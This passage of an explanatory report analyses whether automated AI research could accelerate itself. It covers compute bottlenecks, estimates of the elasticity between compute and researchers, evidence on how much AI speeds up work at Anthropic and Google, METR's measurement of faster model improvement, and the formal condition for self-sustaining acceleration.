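They attribute the rest to improvements that save more compute in larger models. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy accuracy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The researchers then extrapolated to about 10^22 operations, where the trend for notable AI models stood in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that switching from the LSTM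 to an early form of the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6.

Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply.

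A company can therefore record rising efficiency without inventing anything, just by training larger models, because the transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large models of one modern design. Their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but does not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

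These results rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the estimate for 2023 assumes that the pattern continues up to about 100,000 times more compute. The experiments also left out changes in data. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

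If the finding holds, AI systems that took over research at a company with fixed training compute would lack the source of most past gains. But developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with no prospect of more compute would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

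### Why compute might limit automated research

Imagine that AI systems can do everything that an AI company's researchers do, while the company's stock of chips stays the same. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out a case for a limit before disputing it. The case has four premises:

1. Researchers cannot tell by thought alone which changes will improve a model, so they have to run experiments.
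2. Experiments need compute, and extra researchers cannot quickly supply more of it.
3. Good planning saves some compute, but beyond a certain point more thought cannot make up for missing experiments.
4. The easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more experiments than the last.

If all four are true, AI labour can raise the pace of progress only up to a ceiling. After that, the pace falls, because the same number of experiments produces smaller and smaller gains.

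Few people dispute that AI research needs experiments, or that new chips and data centres take years to build. Evidence from many industries also supports the idea that ideas get harder to find. Most of the disagreement is over how far thought can replace experiments, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, companies respond by using σ per cent more compute per researcher. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

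### Where the ceiling would be

A standard formula turns this elasticity into a ceiling:

pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute and L is research labour, both set to 1 at today's levels. The coefficients of one half give the two inputs equal weight. The exponent ρ has the same role as θ in Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks, but here the company cannot move money from one input to the other, because its compute is fixed.

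With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to nothing, and the pace approaches (½)^(−1), or 2. With σ at 0.9, ρ is −1/9, and the limit is (½)^(−9), or 512. The table shows the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, for different amounts of labour and the same compute:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
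| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run an AI workforce equal to at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so labour would grow about a thousandfold. If σ is 0.9, progress would then be 17 times as fast, far below the ceiling of 512 times.

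The limits also depend on giving the two inputs equal weights. In this formula, an input's weight corresponds to its share of spending today, if companies spend efficiently. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so a weight of two thirds for compute may be more realistic. With that weight, the limits fall from 2 to 1.5 and from 512 to 38.

One estimate of σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 5 with equal weights. Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and thinks σ probably lies between about 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

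His objections to borrowing figures from other industries are more persuasive. The economic studies often cover periods in which the ratio of labour to capital only doubled, while automated research might raise it a thousandfold. The studies also tend to find higher values over longer periods, when firms have time to reorganise production around the more plentiful input. These are good reasons to distrust a ceiling of 5, but they don't establish a higher one.

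### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering a company's headcount, average pay, compute and chip rental price. They then examined how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

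In their first version, the input is research compute, and the estimated σ is 2.58. Researchers and compute would then be strong substitutes, and limited compute would put no ceiling on progress. In their second version, the input is the number of experiments the size of the company's biggest training runs, and the estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

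The same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, while a company's staff grows tenfold and its research compute and largest training run each grow a thousandfold. Research compute per employee has risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in relative price, so σ is 2 (log 100 / log 10).

If we count only experiments the size of the largest run, the company can afford as many as before but has ten times the staff, so experiments per employee have fallen tenfold. Each experiment needs a thousand times as much compute, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. A tenfold fall in experiments per employee after a 100-fold rise in their relative price gives a σ of 0.5 (log 10 / log 100).

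The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models that companies release, which cannot be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it always equalled a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research compute was about nine times the compute used for final training runs, although the two sources may define training differently.

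A wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the ratio changed over time. The second version is especially vulnerable, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. Neither figure is clearly different from 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements.

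### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), argue that experiments are the best way to improve on such shaky evidence. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, describe one possible design, in which an AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress. Because that is expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

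Doubling the number of researchers, however, would reveal little about σ. In the formula with equal weights, twice the labour multiplies progress by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.40 if it is 0.9, and by 1.47 if it is 2.58. Managers could hardly notice such small differences, and a trial with a few dozen teams could hardly detect them. With ten times the labour, the factors are 1.8, 2.9 and 4.6. Companies could probably afford that much extra labour only by using AI agents, and the result would then apply to the agents' abilities at the time.

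### Small runs and better choices

The argument that compute limits AI research is weaker if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, a company can do a thousand of them with the compute for one large run. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small runs already works. But switching to experiments that are smaller by a fixed factor raises the pace of research only once. To keep compute from becoming a limit, researchers would have to learn from runs that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the largest run's compute.

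The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already visible in tiny models, so a small experiment would have picked the right design. But that experiment would have shown a gain of about eightfold, with little hint of the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues infer for large models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. Researchers who test methods in small models first would also discard any that do badly there but well in large models.

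Davidson adds that when better algorithms double efficiency, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that the frontier moves up just as fast. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for frontier-sized experiments has been shrinking for a decade without slowing progress. The growth rates given earlier support his claim that capacity has been shrinking. If the largest runs grow 4 to 5 times a year and the supply of chips grows 3.3 times, the number of such runs the chips can support falls by between a sixth and a third every year.

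The other half is less certain if Gundlach and colleagues are right. In that case, larger training runs would have raised measured efficiency even if a shortage of experiments had slowed the search for new methods, so steady measured progress is weak evidence that experiments were plentiful.

Better researchers may also waste fewer runs by choosing more promising ideas, finding errors before training starts and stopping hopeless runs early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the quality of researchers, which studies of factory labour do not cover. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems can in some situations already predict better than human experts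 which research ideas will work.

If one trial run in ten teaches researchers something useful, skipping the other nine would make a fixed amount of compute at most ten times as productive. Further gains would have to come from smaller runs or from methods that need few experiments, such as better data or better software around an existing model. Davidson stresses that only one of these routes has to work.

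### Many researchers at once

Even with plenty of compute, a thousand times as many researchers may not produce a thousand times the progress, because they may duplicate each other's work. The exponent λ in the idea production function, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls the "stepping-on-toes parameter", measures this loss. If λ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in research effort speeds up progress about 32-fold.

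This loss comes on top of any shortage of compute. With σ at 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour raises effective research effort 17-fold, and a λ of 0.5 reduces that to a fourfold gain in progress. Whitfill and Wu leave measuring λ in AI research to later work. Copies of one AI model might duplicate more work than people do, since they start with the same knowledge and may propose the same experiment, or less, if they keep a shared record of what they have tried.

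Some research cannot run in parallel because each step depends on the result of the one before. Twelve two-week trial runs, each building on the last, take 24 weeks however many researchers there are. Faster thinking shortens only the gaps between runs. If final training takes three months, a company can train at most four successive generations of models a year. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this limit, repeated post-training of the same model and more efficient training, but consider it unclear how much either can help.

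A METR test described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI agents may run out of good ideas first. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on agents and chips. The agents' results come from a single run, so another might have got further.

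## How much AI now speeds up the work of AI developers

AI companies and their staff have given figures for how much AI speeds up their own research, ranging from less than 2 times to more than 50. The figures differ mainly because they are based on different measures, such as how much code engineers produce, how long AI takes to complete a set task, estimates of how much of the research AI leads, or how fast the company's models improve. The rate at which models improve is the most informative measure of progress, but it is hard to measure and even harder to explain. The amount of code is the easiest to measure and the least informative.

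### Code written by AI

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

These figures imply that most of Claude's code is in addition to what people used to write. If an engineer's daily output in 2024 was 1 unit of code, it is now 8, of which Claude writes about 6.4. At most 1 unit of Claude's code can replace the old human output, and the rest is code that nobody would have written at the old pace. People probably did not type all of the remaining 1.6 units, because some of that code is generated automatically and Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work.

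Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so counting it as four years saved would overstate the gain, as in METR's example of the academic's website. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

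A later study by two Anthropic economists and two outside researchers found that commits per engineer had risen about fivefold in six months. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports their warning that producing more code doesn't necessarily mean the code is better.

The same study suggests that the engineers are now limited partly by the time they have to respond to and supervise AI. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* But agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer or approve something. If the count of hours includes this waiting, agents were active for about 1.2 hours for each hour an employee worked. Setting up and supervising AI grew from 10 per cent of interactive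 sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026.

OpenAI's best-known figure is that the share of its research compute used by coding agents rose 100-fold. This measures an input and doesn't show how much research the agents completed with the extra compute. But OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it evidently thought the agents were worth more. Cunningham and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research.

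### Set tasks and real training code

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same tests. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

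Since the task stayed the same, the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that the models improved at this kind of work. But the result also depends on how wasteful the original program was, so companies should not expect their real training runs to become 52 times as fast. A program that wastes 98 per cent of its time can become 50 times as fast, but engineers have presumably removed most such waste from the programs that train Claude.

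Google has reported smaller gains on code it actually uses. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes results from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which Gemini models write many versions of a program and build on the best ones. By June 2025 the system had sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23 per cent. (A kernel here is a small program that does one core calculation on a chip.) AlphaEvolve had also found a better rule for scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power.

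If the kernel took up 5 per cent of training time, making it 23 per cent faster would shorten training by about 1 per cent. The scheduling rule frees a lot of hardware at a company of Google's size. But if Google's computing power grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year, the company would add the same amount in about two days. AlphaEvolve found real improvements that people had not, but they had only a small effect on the pace of AI development. These results are more than a year old, so newer systems may have found larger improvements.

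A model's ability to choose what to try next is harder to test than its ability to speed up a program. Anthropic searched research sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a detour, and found 129. It showed Claude models the work up to each detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

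Anthropic picked moments when researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models chose better only about 20 per cent of the time. If Mythos Preview chooses better 64 per cent of the time when researchers choose badly and 20 per cent of the time otherwise, it would choose better in half of all cases only if researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time.

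The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more useful because it compares two models on the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

### Work that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most now. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

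Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic made these estimates by using its own models to rate Slack messages and other internal records.

The share of tasks that AI leads can rise without AI taking over any work from people. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, all led by people, and adds 35 minor ones, led by Claude, because they now take so little effort. Claude now leads 26 per cent of the tasks (35 out of 135), but people still lead every task they led before.

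The index also measures involvement rather than speed. Converting it into a speed-up requires knowing how much human time each level saves. In a hypothetical example, work that used to take people 100 hours consists of 26 hours at AL4, 64 at AL3 and 10 below that. Supervising the AL4 work takes a tenth of the old time, and the last 10 hours don't change. If collaboration halves the time for the AL3 work, the total falls to about 45 hours, a speed-up of 2.2 times. If collaboration saves only a fifth, the total is about 64 hours and the speed-up is 1.6 times. The result depends far more on the time saved at AL3 than on the 26 per cent at AL4 that made the headlines.

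Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code completes a job without corrections, again using a Claude model as the judge. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Roughly one session in four still failed, needed a person to step in or had no clear outcome.

### A whole project with a clear score

In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a research project that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The agents investigated an AI safety question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the results on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers.

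Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap. The AI agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours in total. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, who might have closed more of the gap with more time. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A score lets agents discard failed attempts without asking anyone, as Lean does in mathematics. When Anthropic tried the winning method on models of the size it releases, the benefit did not carry over cleanly. The experiment shows that agents can search well for a high score, but it leaves some doubt about whether the score measured what the researchers wanted to know.

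### What the staff believe

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work such as the 800 fixes.

Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and Cunningham and colleagues say the estimate is very likely too high. There is good reason for caution, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) made similar objections to an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

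Anthropic's management has been more cautious than its staff. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

### How fast the models improve

The strongest evidence on the pace of progress comes from a study METR carried out inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR saw information about training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of benchmarks. METR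 widened the range to between 1.3 and 3 times to allow for other sources of uncertainty.

The index measures how much models improve, which the other figures leave out. If engineers produced eight times as much code but none of it led to better models, the index would not rise any faster.

The acceleration could still have causes other than AI. METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain it, and attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research and development. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which agrees with the company's statement in August that AI had less than doubled the pace. But the split is highly uncertain, and at the upper end of METR's range, AI alone would have made progress well over twice as fast.

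METR also had doubts about the main figure. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may have improved more on these than on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from the report, and METR acknowledged that this included most of the evidence it considered most useful in supporting its conclusions. Anthropic said the removed details could help other developers. METR's estimate is still more credible than a company's count of its own code, because METR is an outside organisation and saw the evidence before it was removed.

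Some employees said in informal Slack polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That is more than six times the acceleration METR measured in the models themselves.

### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

The large gap between code and progress could have several causes. Some of the extra code is minor work that nobody would have paid for before. The rest has to pass review, which Anthropic describes as a new bottleneck. The company also now has far more ideas than it can pursue. Among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, releases likewise rose far less than lines of code.

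Computing power could account for much of what remains. Suppose the staff are right that AI lets them do the work of four times as many researchers, while compute stays the same. With the formula from the previous section and equal weights for labour and compute, progress would be 1.6 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, 1.9 times as fast if it is 0.9, and only 2.3 times as fast if it is 2.58, the highest estimate by Whitfill and Wu. With a weight of two thirds for compute, the first two figures fall to 1.3 and 1.6. METR's result is therefore compatible with a fourfold gain for each researcher, but doesn't prove it.

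Agents that work alone may also run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham and Shetty compare such an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but reaches only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

apples left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the robots' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on robots, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and robots find apples for that money. Spending on robots appears only in the term for the lower branches, so only people can pick the apples higher up, however much the company spends on robots.

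A training program might have 100 possible improvements of equal value, 30 of which agents can find. Engineers have already made half of those 30 and half of the other 70, leaving 15 that agents can find and 35 that they can't. The engineers find 10 per cent of the remaining improvements each month, so they would make 5 in the next month. If agents find all 15 in a weekend, they make as much progress as the engineers would have made in about three and a half months.

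After that, progress returns to its old percentage rate. Each month the engineers still find 10 per cent of the remaining improvements, which now comes to 3.5. Running the agents again adds nothing. But in the models from earlier sections, better AI either multiplies what researchers can do or adds to their number, and the faster pace lasts.

A company trying to limit its costs would stop using agents before they had found every improvement within their reach. If agents find improvements ten times as fast as people for the same money, the equation implies that the company should switch back to people once the agents have found about three quarters of the 15. By then, so few are left for the agents to find that people, who can search the whole program, find more per dollar.

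### Evidence for low-hanging improvements

METR ran an early test of AI agents on research engineering tasks. All the agents beat human experts when each had two hours, but with eight hours the experts beat the best agents and were still improving rapidly. The test used models that are now old, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so today's agents should stay ahead for longer.

More recent evidence comes from the NanoGPT competition, where contributors have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 since May 2024. By spring 2026, competitors had set 77 records, and four recent improvements were credited partly to AI. Cunningham and Shetty describe two of these, which were much smaller than the best human contributions:

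| Improvement | Found by | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, a new method for adjusting the model during training | people | 21% |
| Extra connections between layers, an idea from image analysis | people | 8% |
| Faster library calls in place of slow loops | AI | about 1.2% |
| Two chip operations merged into one | AI | about 0.9% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because the human contributions in the table date from 2024, when the program was slower and large gains were easier to find. But the human contributions also include Muon, which developers of much larger models have since adopted, whereas the AI contributions are standard techniques that would speed up many programs.

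The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a similar experience when he let an agent improve the training of another small model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Many of these changes were adjustments to settings, and Karpathy said they were not yet groundbreaking research, but he had not found them himself.

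The model also helps explain why Mythos Preview made one program 52 times as fast while AlphaEvolve improved Google's kernel by only 23 per cent. Presumably Anthropic's test program still had many easy improvements left to make, while Google's engineers had already made most of the easy ones to their kernel.

The size of each jump in progress depends on how much an agent can improve an algorithm. In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could match the improvements from about a week of professional work, and in another about a month, so the estimate is very loose. Suppose one engineer works full time on an algorithm and a better agent comes out every 13 weeks. If each new agent adds a week's worth of improvements, the algorithm improves 8 per cent faster than with the engineer alone. If each adds a month's worth, it improves about a third faster. Frequent releases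 can therefore make a series of jumps look like steadily faster progress, but only if each new agent can improve the algorithm further than the last could.

As Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge, the apple-picking model leaves out the help that AI gives to people. That omission is serious for Anthropic, where METR found that researchers used AI models mainly as assistants. If AI helps people find the harder improvements sooner, the gain lasts as long as there are such improvements left to find. The model also leaves out the work that human discoveries create for agents, such as tuning the settings of a new optimizer like Muon. Easy improvements may therefore run out more slowly than the model's equation implies.

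### What outsiders could check

Anyone can rerun the record programs in the NanoGPT competition and time them. Outsiders can also test how capable released models are, but without figures for training compute they can hardly tell whether improvements came from better research or larger training runs. Almost all the other evidence depends on private records. Outsiders cannot count the code merged at Anthropic, for example, or confirm that a scheduling rule saved Google 0.7 per cent of its compute.

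Companies could easily let others check some of these figures. For example, Anthropic could publish its training-code task so that others could run it on released models and see how inefficient the starting program is.

To make measures of delegation comparable, Epoch AI has proposed a shared list of the tasks that make up AI research, modelled on the same US database of occupations as SciNet. Companies could then sort their usage records by task, such as writing code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next. At present, two companies could both report that AI leads a quarter of their research and mean different things. Researchers could also use the list to survey how much time AI saves on each task, which is the information still needed to convert Anthropic's index into an estimate of the speed-up.

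Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they think companies could publish, including the compute used to train models since 2024, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the split of research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. In a note on their paper, METR writes that the greatest uncertainty is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

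Outsiders with access could check figures that a company won't publish. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its employees. They could test whether the automation index gives the same result when people, or another company's model, rate a sample of the work. But METR's study showed that giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence.

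Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. A company could run one by giving each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. Everyone would still have AI, so researchers would have less reason to refuse than the programmers who dropped out of METR's second experiment. The trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next, and a few weeks may be too short for better research to lead to better models.

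## When faster AI research would keep accelerating itself

METR's study found that Anthropic's models have recently improved almost twice as fast as before. But AI companies have been hiring people and buying chips all along, and progress might slow again if they stopped. Progress would keep accelerating without more people and chips only if each new model sped up research on the next one enough.

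### Good's argument and its missing premise

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines could start such a process by themselves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the passage, which comes down to four steps:

1. An "ultraintelligent machine" could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
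3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Suppose each machine designs a successor that does research twice as fast, and the first design takes 12 months. If each design needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each needs three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though every machine is better than the one before.

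Good's argument therefore also requires that each gain in capability raise research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next gain. This can be true or false at any level of intelligence. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), acceleration can begin while people still do part of the research, and it may not begin even when machines do all of it.

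### Feedback, automation, acceleration and explosion

People use "recursive self-improvement" for several different things. Cunningham and colleagues separate four:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback | The results of research help with later research |
| Full automation | AI can improve the technology by itself at least as well as human researchers, at the same cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing |
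| Intelligence explosion | AI capability becomes infinite in a finite time |

Technologies often help improve themselves, but this feedback is usually weak. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, yet sustaining Moore's law still took more and more researchers. Fully automating research makes the feedback stronger, but progress can still slow down if improvements become hard enough to find.

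Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This definition is more useful for planning, since nobody expects infinite capability. An explosion of this kind that comes from better software alone requires self-sustaining acceleration, but that acceleration might be too slight or stop too early to produce one.

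In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. This is a forecast of full automation, not of whether the successors would arrive faster and faster.

### The condition for acceleration

Good's missing premise can be written as a formula. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the total research effort of people, AI systems and experimental compute. The idea production function from the first section gives

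growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Now suppose A rises by 1 per cent while the number of people and the amount of compute stay the same.

1. The next improvements are harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β per cent.
2. Training produces a more capable model. Call the rise in capability c per cent.
3. The better model adds to research effort. If effort rises by x per cent for each 1 per cent of capability, it rises by x × c per cent in total.
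4. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ × x × c per cent.

Progress speeds up if the gain in step 4 is larger than the loss in step 1, so λ × x × c has to exceed β. Dividing by β gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use:

(λ/β) × x × c > 1

The first term, λ/β, is the return to research. The second is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and the third is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. A grows at a constant percentage rate if the product of the three terms is exactly 1, and at a falling percentage rate if it is below 1.

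### Putting numbers into the condition

The return to research, λ/β, can be estimated from past growth. When efficiency (A) grows at a steady rate, the growth in effort just offsets the rising difficulty, so the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1 (ln 3 / ln 3).

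They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among past models, scores rose by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. If a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, c is about 6.5 (15 / ln 10). In these units, x is the proportional rise in research effort for each additional ECI point.

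The condition is then 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be more than about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for progress to be self-sustaining, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

Nobody has measured x directly, but the survey of Anthropic's staff allows a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little or no proven benefit for programmers. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, x is ln 4 / 16, or about 0.09. The product is then 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. To reach the threshold, the same 16-point gain would have had to raise research effort almost 12-fold.

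This estimate combines figures for two different models, because the staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. A larger problem is the return to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published estimates for several fields, three of which appear in the table with the values of 1 and 2 for comparison:

| Basis for the return to research | Return | x must exceed | Product if x is 0.087 |
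|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Assumption by Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| Round figure for comparison | 2 | 0.08 | 1.13 |

With a return of 2, the threshold falls to about 0.08 and the same fourfold uplift is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A return of 2 is quite possible. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still triples, the return is 2.1. If instead AI agents now make effort grow tenfold a year and efficiency only triples, the return is about 0.5. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on an estimate of the return that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

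### Is x too high, or rising?

The fourfold uplift probably makes x look too high, both because it is the staff's own estimate and because it measures the output of people, who account for about a third of development costs. If compute stays the same and researchers and compute can replace each other to a moderate degree, a fourfold gain for people raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold (4^(1/3)). That puts x at about 0.03 and the product at 0.19, or 0.38 with a return of 2, so doubling the return no longer changes the conclusion.

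But x is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have raised productivity much more than the first. Suppose that AI had multiplied productivity by 1.3 after the first eight points and by 4 after all 16. Then x would have been 0.03 over the first eight points and 0.14 over the last eight, and the latter is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think x is probably rising, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

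They also give a formula that helps explain why x might rise:

x = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

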